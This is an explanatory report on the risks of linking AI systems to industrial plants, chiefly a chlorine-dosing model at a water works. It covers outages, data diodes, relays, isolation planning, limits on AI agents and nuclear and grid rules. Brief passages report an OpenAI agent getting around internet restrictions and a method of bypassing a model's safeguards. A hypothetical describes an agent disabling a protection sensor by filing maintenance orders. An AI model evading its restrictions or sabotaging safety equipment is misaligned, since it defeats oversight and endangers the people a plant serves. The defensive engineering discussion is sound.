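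The danger depends on how soon the plant needs the AI system's next answer and what its equipment does without one. NCSC asks operators to settle both points before they make a connection, in a written business case that covers, among other things, whether the connection would make the plant reliant on outside services and whether a failed link would disrupt critical processes.

### Late advice and late commands

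An engineer loses almost nothing if a maintenance recommendation arrives an hour late, but a control system may have no use for an answer that is one second late. The figures below are rough, and plants vary a good deal.

| Task | How soon the answer must come |
|---|---|
| Holding a motor at a steady speed | Thousandths of a second |
| Cutting off a faulty power line | About a tenth of a second |
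| Regulating pressure or flow in a pipe | About a second |
| Changing a chlorine set point | Minutes |
| Recommending maintenance | Hours or days |

Distance alone makes a remote AI system too slow for the fastest of these tasks. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. Network equipment and the model's calculations add further delay, and a large language model often takes several seconds to answer wherever it runs.

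A late command can also do more harm than a missing one. Suppose an AI system controls the level in a tank, and once a minute corrects the level by half the measured error. If the tank starts 8 centimetres too full, the error shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. But if every reading arrives three minutes late, the system keeps draining the tank after the level is right. After five minutes the tank is 10 centimetres too low, after twelve it is 12 centimetres too high, and after nineteen it is more than 14 centimetres too low. The swings keep growing until the tank overflows or runs dry.

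A slow link delivers outdated commands that look current, so it can be worse than a dead link, which is obvious. Engineers can protect against this by timestamping every message and having the controller reject any that are too old.

The dosing model at the water works sends a set point every few minutes, and the on-site controller does the fast work, so a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter there.

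### Broken links and cloud outages

A longer outage at the water works could matter a great deal if it began just before a storm. The controller would hold the last set point, 1.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which normally leaves 0.5 at the outlet. Suppose the incoming water uses up an extra 0.1 with each hour of the storm, and takes three hours to cross the tank. Water that enters three hours into the storm would then reach the outlet at six hours with 0.2 left, the level at which the second sensor closes the valve.

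An alarm on the outlet sensor would sound too late to prevent this. If engineers set it at 0.3, it goes off five hours into the storm, when two hours' worth of underdosed water is already in the tank. The operators need an alarm for the lost link. If the controller raises one after 15 minutes without a message, the operators have two and three-quarter hours to start dosing by hand.

Some plants cope well with a lost link. On 24 February 2022 attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, and the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity because each had its own controls on site, but any that developed a fault then needed a visit.

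Missing data shut down a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008 an engineer updated the software on an office computer that collected data from one of the plant's control systems. The update made the two systems keep matching data, so restarting the office computer also reset the data on the control side. The protection system treated the missing values as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the reactor down. The Washington Post reported that June that the reactor was off for 48 hours. The protection system worked as designed, and for a reactor a needless shutdown is much better than a missed emergency. But a water works that closed its outlet valve whenever data went missing would soon leave the towns it supplies without water.

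Cloud services fail less often than most office equipment, but their failures can last for hours. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted online services around the world. Amazon traced it to two automatic processes that interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database that many of its other services relied on. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but the last of the affected services took more than fourteen hours to recover. If a storm had reached the water works during such an outage, the operators would have had to dose by hand.

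### On-site servers fail too

Supporters of connected AI can argue that an on-site machine at a waterworks is more likely to fail than a large cloud service. Cloud companies have spare servers, backup generators and engineers on duty all night, while a small utility may have one AI server and nobody who can repair it.

An on-site server and a cloud service can have similar downtime, as some invented figures show. A server that breaks down once every five years and takes three days to replace is down for an average of 14.4 hours a year. A cloud service that works 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year, but the plant also needs an internet line, and an equally reliable line brings the total to about 17.5 hours. A second on-site server would cut the average downtime to a minute or two a year if the two failed independently, but they may share a power supply and a software fault. Two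 internet lines can likewise run through the same trench, where digging can cut both.

Isolation doesn't guarantee a reliable AI system, as the reply says, but average hours of downtime don't show when the outages happen. The storm that muddies the river can also bring down telephone lines, so the link is most likely to fail when the forecasts matter most. The storm can cut the power to an on-site server as well. The utility can't supply backup power to its telephone company, but it can run the server at little extra cost from a backup generator that already keeps the pumps running.

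### When a provider withdraws a model

More backup machines don't help if the provider has to switch the model off. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall but complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

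The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return to the company's own platforms the next day, and to those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". GovConWire reports that the government had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

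The model was only three days old, so it was very unlikely to be running any plant, and its suspension is little guide to what would happen to one. But the suspension did show that a provider can lose the right to supply a model within hours, for nearly three weeks, over a dispute that did not involve its customers. Operators outside the United States are more exposed to this risk. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, and a provider that could verify nationality would presumably have cut off only them. A Finnish water works might then have lost the service while an American one kept it.

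Governments can also restrict a model before its general release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This causes less trouble for a plant, because the plant does not yet depend on the model.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which it admits blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An engineer who asks for help with a faulty controller program might therefore get an answer from a model that the plant has never tested. An agreement to freeze the model's version also has to cover the filters and the choice of substitute.

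OpenAI's pause in September 2026 seems to have had much less effect on customers. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, so the wording could alarm an operator whose AI agent depended on one of those models.

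OpenAI's 11-day pause in frontier model training appears to have applied to its own use of the models, since The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming training and "internal inference" on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use released models. Work on customer-facing products had continued through an earlier pause that summer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

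The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that the September pause in training has ended. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. A pause in training can affect a plant that is waiting for a corrected version of its model, even if its current version keeps running.

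An AI system on the plant's own server can still depend on its supplier. Some software regularly contacts the supplier's server to confirm that the customer has a paid licence, and stops working if it gets no reply. TechInformed reports that CISA has asked makers of industrial control systems to identify such licences, because they could prevent operators from disconnecting in an emergency or even from practising a disconnection. Before buying a local AI system, an operator should disconnect it from the network for a month to see whether it still runs.

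### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of detection rules. Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time.

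Many customers had delayed new versions of CrowdStrike's program as a precaution. The setting they used didn't apply to files of detection rules, so they received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else. An operator whose AI provider has agreed not to change the model could have a similar problem if the provider changes another part of the service.

An update to the water works' dosing model could fail less visibly. The software might keep running but give every customer a chlorine dose at the bottom of the permitted range. The provider can limit the damage by updating two of its forty sites first and waiting a week, which works if the fault shows up every day. If the fault appears only in storm water, a dry week at both sites won't reveal it, and the provider will then send it to the other thirty-eight.

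An isolated plant waits weeks before installing updates, so it would probably have avoided the faulty CrowdStrike update. But detection rules are urgent because they describe new attacks, and a plant that delays them all is less protected against those attacks. A dosing model rarely needs an urgent update, so waiting does less harm.

### Forty plants, one provider

Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI models, cloud providers and update channels can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. The expected number of failures doesn't show this danger. Suppose forty water works each have a 1% chance per year of losing their AI system for a week. The expected number of failures is 0.4 a year (40 × 0.01), whether each works has its own server or all forty depend on one provider.

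If the causes are entirely separate, the chance that at least one works fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%, and the chance that all forty fail is 0.01<sup>40</sup>, which is effectively zero. If they share a single cause, years with failures are far rarer but much worse, with a 1% chance that all forty fail together and a 99% chance that none fails.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much help is available. Suppose the region has enough spare operators and water tankers to support three works at once. If the failures have separate causes, the chance that four or more works fail in the same year is about 0.07%, and even then they might not fail in the same week. If they share one cause, the chance that the region runs out of help is 1%, about fifteen times as high.

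If a tenth of each works' risk of failure comes from a shared provider and the rest is independent, the chance of four or more failures in a year is about 0.15%, roughly double what it would be if the causes were entirely separate.

A good provider may be more reliable than forty small utilities. If its failure rate were 0.2% a year instead of 1%, every plant would be better off using it, but the region would still run out of help about three times as often as with separate servers. Each manager could therefore make a sensible choice for one plant and leave the region more exposed, which is a reason for somebody to assess the risk to all forty together.

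Using several providers helps only if they don't rely on the same companies or software. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude, which come from rival developers, unavailable to many users. The fault occurred because Cloudflare's systems sent its whole network an oversized file for an AI model that detects automated visitors. Providers can also share security flaws. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI found one in Brotli, a data compression tool built into several widely used web programs.

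Isolated plants can also fail for the same reason if they all install the same model, though they are unlikely to install it on the same day.

### Working without the AI

A plant that loses its AI can go back to ordinary automation, have people do the work, or shut down. At the water works, the controller could return to adjusting the dose based on readings from a downstream sensor, which is slower but needs no outside connection. Engineers have to keep this older program installed and tested, and decide in advance what triggers the switch to it. If the controller drops abruptly from a high storm dose to the normal one while the river is still dirty, the fallback can cause an underdose.

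Operating by hand also takes more people, because one operator can watch forty pumping stations on a screen but can't drive to all of them. According to TechInformed's account of Australian government advice, automated processes that run between the plant and other networks will break when staff isolate the plant, and the minimum service may be very different from normal operation. A utility that has cut staff because the AI made them unnecessary may have nobody to carry out its fallback procedure.

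The remaining staff may also have lost the skill to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the situations it can't handle, which are usually the hardest.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that using AI can weaken people's skills within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other factors may have contributed to the decline, and dosing chlorine is a different skill. But these were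 experienced specialists who still did some examinations without AI, whereas plant operators may go years without dosing chlorine by hand during a storm.

Suppose the water works has five shift teams and twenty storms a year. Before the works installed the AI, each team handled about four storms a year. If the AI now handles them all, a new operator may have no experience of dosing through a storm when the system first fails. The manager could switch the AI to advice only for one storm in four, which gives each team about one a year. The operators would choose the dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the controller's band and the second sensor would still protect the towns from a bad mistake. The water might be slightly less well treated on those days.

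An isolated AI system erodes operators' skills in the same way. If it is more reliable than a connected one, operators will have had even less practice working without it when it fails.

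## Which arrangements lie between full connection and isolation?

The water works benefits most from sending data out to its provider, whose engineers need readings to notice that the dosing model is drifting. An attacker has to send something in to change the dose. Several intermediate designs therefore let data out and block or restrict incoming traffic. Others keep a two-way connection but route it through a relay or leave it switched off most of the time.

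### Readings out, no access in

In its January 2026 connectivity principles, NCSC recommends that a plant copy its archive of readings to a second archive in the buffer zone. Outsiders log in to the copy and never query plant equipment. The water works' provider could then check the forecasts every day without an account on any plant machine.

Software alone can restrict data to one direction. The sending program uses a protocol that needs no reply, and a firewall drops anything that comes back. This costs little, but anyone who can change the firewall's rules can let traffic back in, so NCSC suggests that plants at high risk consider hardware.

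A data diode is a one-way hardware link, often an optical fibre with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. No remote attacker can turn the receiver into a transmitter. But malware that came in on a USB stick could still steal the plant's documents by sending them out through the diode.

A diode also blocks the replies that ordinary network software uses to check whether a message has arrived. Isode, a software vendor, notes that simple diodes don't guarantee delivery. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping handshakes, the opening exchanges in which two machines agree to communicate.

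One remedy for lost messages is to number every message and send it several times. If the link loses one message in 1,000, the losses are independent and each message is sent three times, all three copies will be lost once in a billion times. But the receiving machine will miss every copy sent while it restarts. The numbering shows which readings are missing, but the machine can't request them, so somebody has to phone the plant.

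### One reading and one model update

Suppose the outlet sensor in the water works' one-way design measures 0.42 milligrams of chlorine per litre at 14:00. The controller passes the reading to the supervisory system, which stores it in the plant's archive. A sending machine copies the reading, adds the time and a serial number, and transmits the copy three times through the diode. A receiving machine outside discards the duplicates and saves the reading in the second archive, where the provider's engineers can see it by 14:01. If a week of readings shows that the forecasts have gone wrong, the engineers phone the control room.

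An attacker could also exploit that phone call. If the attacker controls the second archive, they could falsify its readings so that an honest engineer phones with bad advice. The operator should compare the advice with the plant's own screens, and call back on a known number in case the caller is an impostor.

The provider retrains the model outside the plant, using the copied readings, because training needs more computing power than running the finished model. A staff member then downloads the new version to an office computer, checks the provider's signature, scans the file and carries it on a drive to a test machine inside the plant. After the tests, engineers run the new model beside the old one for two weeks, sending the new model's set points only to a log. If the log looks sensible, they switch models and keep the old version in case they need it.

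With this design, a reading leaves the plant in a minute, but an update takes more than two weeks to get in. No one outside can send the plant live commands over the network, though a tampered model can still enter if it passes the tests. The operator also has to buy and maintain the server that runs the model.

A large organisation can host a language model for its own sites. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, describe AI agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. They recommend running the agent's software on a computer with direct access to the instruments, usually on an isolated private network. The language model can run locally or on a service the laboratory provides. The laboratory's service keeps instrument readings inside the organisation only if it doesn't pass them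 to an outside company.

### Why two diodes don't make a safe two-way link

An operator who wants both a cloud-hosted model and the protection of a diode might add a second diode that points inward. Readings would leave through the first diode and set points would arrive through the second, while software inside the plant matched each reply to its request. NCSC calls this design an "anti-pattern", meaning a tempting solution that engineers should avoid.

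The weak point is the software that reads the replies. If it reserves 100 bytes of memory for each message but never checks the length, an attacker who has taken over the provider's server can send 5,000 bytes. The extra bytes overwrite memory that determines what the program does next. The plant's machine then runs the attacker's code, which sends its results out through the other diode. The attacker studies them and sends the next command, and so has a two-way connection even though both diodes are working correctly.

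With only the inward diode, an attacker would get no response from the machine but could still take it over with the first message. The diode doesn't check content, and software that cleans a file after it arrives has to open it first, so a malicious file may exploit a flaw in that software. To accept such a link as a cross-domain solution, NCSC expects hardware to verify at least the structure of untrusted content.

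Such a check can be very strict for a set point. If every message is exactly three digits, a chip with fixed logic can discard everything else. Only 1,000 messages can get through, so engineers can test the receiving software on all of them. The chip still can't check whether 080 is the right dose. The method also doesn't work well for model updates, because a correctly structured file of ten million numbers can still contain a hidden trigger.

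A cross-domain solution combines several such checks to control data flows between networks with different levels of trust. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), it can provide a controlled connection even across an air gap. Common components listed there include diodes, content filters and detonation chambers. A detonation chamber runs a suspicious file on a sealed-off computer so that staff can see what it does. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now describes a cross-domain solution as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves. The guidance is for organisations that expect a targeted attack with serious consequences.

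A regional water works might fit that description, but it would need specialists to design and maintain the pipeline. If it needs only one model update a month, having a careful engineer carry the update in on a removable drive is probably a better use of the money. The equipment makes more sense at a site that needs fresh data from outside all day, such as a grid control room that imports weather forecasts.

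An inward diode can be useful by itself when the data goes to a network where a compromise would be harmless. NCSC gives the example of sending hard-to-inspect security logs into an isolated monitoring network. A malicious log might compromise the monitoring machine, but there would be no network path from that machine to the pumps.

### Relays and part-time connections

The connected water works uses a relay in the buffer zone. The NCSC recommends that suppliers who need access to plant equipment also connect through such an intermediary, and that they all share one well-protected route. Staff can then monitor supplier connections and cut them off at a single point.

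The relay should check each incoming message against a description of a valid one. For the dosing service, a valid message might contain the plant's name, a time within the last ten minutes and a dose within the engineers' band. NCSC adds that checks should cover encoded content. A field may have the right length and format but contain malicious encoded text, so the relay should decode it and check the result.

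A relay blocks direct connections and malformed messages, but it lets through a harmful set point if the dose is within the band. The relay also becomes a target because it has to decrypt traffic to inspect it, and an intruder who takes it over may be able to read or alter everything that passes through. The operator therefore has to update it promptly and replace it before its maker stops supporting it, even if the pumps behind it last another fifteen years.

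NCSC also advises operators to open connections only when they need them. If a supplier needs two hours a month for maintenance, the link is open for about 0.3% of the time. The risk does not fall in proportion, because although a stranger scanning the internet will probably miss the link, an attacker who already controls the supplier's laptop only has to wait for the next session. The protection also depends on who can open the link. If office staff can open it from their computers, so can an intruder in the office network, but a switch on the control room wall requires someone to be in the room.

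Part-time access has few drawbacks beyond some delay in an emergency. It suits repairs and updates, but it is useless for the connected dosing model, which has to send a set point every few minutes.

### Preparing to disconnect

A connected plant can keep its outside links and prepare to lose them. CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme for this purpose, in May 2026. According to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), Matthew Rogers, who leads the agency's work on industrial control security, says the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the plant network. The agency says operators should be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". The Australian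 Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), on which CISA modelled its advice, sets the target at three months.

With twenty storms a year, the connected water works would face about five without its model during a three-month disconnection. In the one-way design, the model would keep running, but if the forest upstream came down on the day the plant disconnected, the outlet valve would close on day 60 unless staff on site had noticed the drift.

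The programme asks operators to identify critical customers, such as military bases, and to set a target for the service those customers must receive. This is harder for water than for electricity. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that an energy utility short of capacity can prioritise one customer over another, but the water sector isn't designed to work that way. A water works may have to supply a whole district in order to supply its hospital.

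In July 2026, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published a more detailed guide. It includes a five-step plan in which a fictional electricity transmission company cuts its less important links first. The table applies the same steps to the connected water works.

| Step | What the electricity company cuts | Effect at the connected water works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the plant network for staff working remotely | Engineers at home can't log in; the AI keeps running |
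| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Office staff can't log in either; the AI keeps running |
| 3 | All links between plant and other networks | The relay loses its link, and the plant goes back to ordinary dosing |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other plant networks | Readings from a neighbouring utility stop |
| 5 | Everything that remains | The plant runs alone |

Operators have to decide in advance what triggers each step. An intruder can reach the controllers within minutes, so an alarm inside the plant may come too late. But if the water works went to step 3 after every government warning, it would have spent much of 2026 without its model. A general warning can trigger the first two steps, which mostly inconvenience staff, but step 3 needs a more specific reason, such as signs of an intruder in the office network.

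NCSC describes two alternatives to cutting off a whole site at once. A plant with well-separated connections can cut off one service, such as an AI provider that has just reported a break-in, and keep the others. A plant with a diode may be able to keep the outward link running while cutting everything else. In the one-way design, the provider could then keep checking the model throughout the crisis, as long as its own internet connection worked.

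The July guide recommends disconnecting systems by unplugging cables rather than changing settings, because an intruder with administrative access can reverse a settings change remotely. Plants that still rely on settings should manage their network equipment over a separate network, from computers used only for that purpose.

Disconnecting can also cut off services that the plant shares with the office. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a notice from an information-sharing body for water utilities, lists network names, backups and virtual machines as well as logins and clocks. If two plant servers can each get login checks from the other or from the office, disconnecting either one causes no trouble, but disconnecting both from the office may lock everyone out. The guide therefore recommends testing all vital systems together and keeping a paper copy of the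 plan.

A short test can still miss slow failures. Suppose a plant runs its AI on site but sets the server's clock from the office network. Once the plant disconnects, the clock falls behind by one second a day. If the controller rejects set points more than a minute old, it will start rejecting all of them after about two months, a failure that an afternoon's test would not reveal.

During isolation, staff also have to check that the plant is still isolated. The agencies suggest that monitoring tools regularly try to connect from the plant to the outside and from the outside to the plant, and raise an alarm if either attempt succeeds. Staff should also inspect the tables that network equipment uses to direct traffic, since a new entry may mean that a link has been restored.

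The guide lists missed updates, infected drives and reduced external visibility among the risks of isolation. The agencies don't present the list as complete, and for a plant that uses AI it should also include drift. WaterISAC adds that many utilities can't physically isolate every site. The guide's advice for operators in that position is to strengthen the boundary and be able to rebuild their vital systems quickly.

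### Limits on what the AI may do

None of these arrangements limits what an AI system can do with the equipment it already controls. The plant needs separate limits for that, which work whether or not there is a link.

Du and colleagues recommend treating an AI agent as a fallible operator and never as a safety controller. Written instructions to the agent don't count as a boundary, because the model may misread them. Limits on the agent's actions belong in the equipment's built-in software or the control system or, if that isn't possible, in ordinary program code that the model can't change. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware.

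They also recommend limiting how often an agent may issue commands. The water works could similarly limit how fast the dose may change. Suppose the band runs from 0.8 to 1.6 milligrams per litre and the controller allows a change of at most 0.05 every 15 minutes. A hijacked model would then need an hour to move the dose from 1.0 to the bottom of the band, which gives the operators time to notice. The storm in the earlier example used up an extra 0.1 an hour, and the controller would still allow increases twice that fast.

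A fixed band protects less when conditions change. In calm weather the water loses 0.5 in the tank, so the lowest permitted dose leaves 0.3 at the outlet. In a storm the loss may reach 0.8, and the same dose leaves nothing. The second sensor would then close the valve and cut off the towns' supply. Engineers could make the controller raise the lowest permitted dose when the river turns cloudy. That would help in most storms, but an attacker could then try to falsify the cloudiness reading.

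A limit works only on the commands that pass through it. One program at the Photon Source sends an agent's commands through the same queue as the instrument's running procedures. The queue handles one operation at a time, so it rejects a command that arrives during a measurement. But Du and colleagues point out that it can't detect an operator moving a motor by hand or a second program that bypasses it. They prefer to put limits as close to the equipment as possible, where all command paths meet. At the water works, that point is the controller, because a limit in the relay would not stop a command from a laptop inside the plant.

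The facility's particle accelerator resembles a power grid more than a single instrument does, because every experiment depends on it and it has one control system with a few million channels. Engineers can't easily divide it into separate zones, so they rely on what the paper calls "gated write authority rather than isolation". Agents mostly read data. When they are allowed to write, software checks that each command goes to a permitted channel and stays within that channel's limit. So far the facility allows such commands only in well-defined measurement procedures. The software can't yet resolve conflicts between two agents that try to control the same equipment.

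This is useful evidence that engineers can build such limits around working agents, but weaker evidence that the limits would hold, because the authors built many of these systems themselves and report no trial in which an agent or an attacker tried to get past the limits. A research facility can also stop an experiment more easily than a waterworks can stop supplying water.

Protection systems need the strictest limit: the AI should have no way to reach them. At the water works, the second chlorine sensor should have its own wiring and no network path from the AI server. An agent that files maintenance orders might still disable the sensor through the staff. It could schedule the sensor for removal on the night of a storm, and a technician would carry out the order in good faith. Work on the protection system should therefore require a request from a person who has checked why the work is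 needed.

NCSC goes further and says that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over plant equipment. Under a strict reading, the dosing model in all three designs could only recommend doses, and a person would have to approve each one.

### Human approval under time pressure

Du and colleagues want a person to confirm any action that is consequential or can't be undone. A software change can remove this step. The program with the queue carries out each command immediately and leaves approval to the software around the model. If engineers connect an agent whose software has no approval step, the agent will move equipment without review.

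The paper doesn't measure how well people carry out these checks, and they would probably do worse on a busy night. Suppose an agent at the water works proposes changes to doses, pumps and valves, and an operator needs two minutes to check each one. Five proposals an hour would take ten minutes to check. Sixty an hour during a storm would take two hours, so even an operator with no other work could spend only one minute on each.

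If one proposal in 100 is harmful, the 360 proposals made during a six-hour storm will include 3.6 harmful ones on average. An unhurried operator who catches 90% of them would miss an average of 0.36 per storm, and might miss at least one in about a third of storms. If haste cuts the catch rate to 50%, the average rises to 1.8. These rates are invented, but the operator's workload does rise during storms, when a mistake would do the most damage.

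Rejecting any request the operator has no time to read works well when an agent asks to reprogram a controller, but it is a bad rule for dosing, because keeping the old dose through a storm can close the outlet valve within six hours.

The operator can avoid some of this by approving a range before the storm arrives, such as any set point between 1.0 and 1.4 until midnight. The controller would enforce both the range and the deadline. This fits Du and colleagues' advice to tie each approval to a specific target and conditions, recheck it just before the action, and never let an agent reuse an old approval. Changes to the controller's program can wait until the storm is over.

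## What do regulators and security agencies require?

The operator of the water works may not be free to choose among these arrangements. A binding rule can forbid a connection, restrict it, or only require the operator to justify it. Advice from a security agency is not binding by itself, though an operator who ignores it may have to explain why after an accident. The rules differ greatly between sectors, and few were written with AI in mind.

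### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most specific document on AI in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is advisory. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued it jointly. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI's particular risks, decide whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fallbacks.

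Under the second principle, CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before they consider a newer and more complex one. This check comes before any question about connection. If an extra sensor and a simple formula could handle storms at the water works, the operator would not need an AI system for that task.

Operators who choose AI should prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. The one-way design fits this preference well, but the connected water works doesn't, because its provider needs a permanent inbound path for set points. Operators should also ask vendors whether a product can run without continuous internet access, and have the contract state when they may switch off its AI features.

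The agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, and they judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Both points apply whether or not the system is connected to the internet. If an AI system updates control logic, the agencies want a safety threshold or a separate sensor to bring in a person. Operators should also decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before the plant returns to ordinary automation.

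The agencies give engineering reasons for these preferences but no measurements of how much safety each one adds. They also refer operators to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary too. An operator can therefore connect an AI system against this advice without breaking a law, unless a rule for its sector forbids it.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants have had a binding cyber security rule since 2009. The current text, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires "high assurance" that a plant's computers and networks are adequately protected against cyberattack. It covers equipment for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. The plant's owner must submit a security plan for approval and evaluate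 every change to protected equipment before making it. If an AI system ran on this equipment, each new version of the model would presumably count as a change.

The rule doesn't forbid connections. It also doesn't mention one-way links, which appear instead in Regulatory Guide 5.71. The guide describes a way to comply that the regulator's staff accept. Owners may propose another method, but they must show that it meets the rule. The guide's current version dates from February 2023, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

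The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft for that version describes an acceptable network with five levels of protection. The numbering is the reverse of the Purdue model's, so Level 4 holds the most important plant equipment, not the office computers. Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, preferably through one-way hardware. An AI system outside could read plant data that had crossed both boundaries but could not send a set point in. If the water works' dosing controller were nuclear safety equipment, the connected design would not fit this network, but the other two could.

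The draft doesn't treat a data diode as sufficient. Attackers can get around one through suppliers, portable drives, wireless equipment or physical access, so the commission's staff also expect controls that detect unauthorised changes and help the plant recover. The draft says that having no data connections greatly improves a system's security, but that owners should still protect such a system as diligently as a connected one. It recommends that inspectors trace every communication cable to its end and look for undocumented connections, and it applies the rule to maintenance laptops. Undocumented connections and maintenance laptops are the weaknesses that let Slammer into Davis-Besse and Stuxnet into Natanz.

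In practice, the nuclear industry has largely chosen isolation. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* states that air gaps or hardware devices separate critical safety and security systems from the internet, leaving them no direct or indirect access to it. The institute represents the industry, so this statement describes the industry's own policy and is not an independent check.

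Plants licensed under the framework for advanced reactors that the commission completed in March 2026 may instead follow a newer, more flexible rule, the eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires "reasonable assurance" and scales the protection to what an attack could cause. The most important test is whether an attack could lead to a radioactive release above set dose limits outside the plant. If a small reactor's physical design kept any release below those limits whatever its computers did, the owner might have a case for connecting equipment that an older plant would have to put behind a diode.

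Neither rule is specific to AI. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper that offers principles but creates no new duties. The regulators suggest judging an AI system by the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy, and relying on established safety engineering while AI standards develop. By those two criteria, an isolated model that could move a reactor's control rods would need far more scrutiny than an internet-connected one that sorts maintenance reports.

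### A proposal to loosen the nuclear rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would let applicants for new conventional licences choose the flexible cyber security rule. A revised guide would drop about 19% of the recommended controls to focus on safety and security "over general cybersecurity hygiene". The commission's summary of these cuts doesn't mention the one-way boundaries. As of May, the final rule was planned for 11 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

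One part of the proposal would relax an actual isolation requirement. Owners may currently store and process safeguards information, which is sensitive but unclassified material about how a plant is protected, only on standalone computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors, and argues that cyber security has matured since it wrote the requirement. The proposal would let staff view the material from networked computers, with the files kept on a protected system. This could make it easier to search such documents with AI. The change would apply to the handling of this information and would not connect plant equipment, such as pumps and valves, to a network.

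The commission also proposes to abolish a separate procedure for reporting cyber incidents, partly because no plant has ever used it. The lack of reports under that procedure is weak evidence that the plants have had no cyber incidents, since owners used the general safety and security procedures instead.

### The North American grid

The nuclear rule covers a plant only up to its first connection with the outside power system. Beyond that point, utilities follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The standards are binding in the United States and much of Canada, and American utilities that break them can be fined more than a million dollars a day.

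The CIP standards restrict connections but don't forbid them. They classify equipment as high, medium or low impact according to how much of the grid it could disturb. A utility must draw an electronic perimeter around high- and medium-impact equipment, block all traffic by default, and record a reason for each kind of traffic it lets through. Staff and vendors who log in from outside must go through an intermediate machine. Low-impact sites face lighter requirements, but they too may allow only necessary traffic.

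The standards also give utilities a reason to choose one-way links. Many of the requirements for medium-impact equipment apply only if someone can reach it from outside over a two-way network connection. Replacing that connection with a data diode that only sends data out saves utilities a good deal of compliance work.

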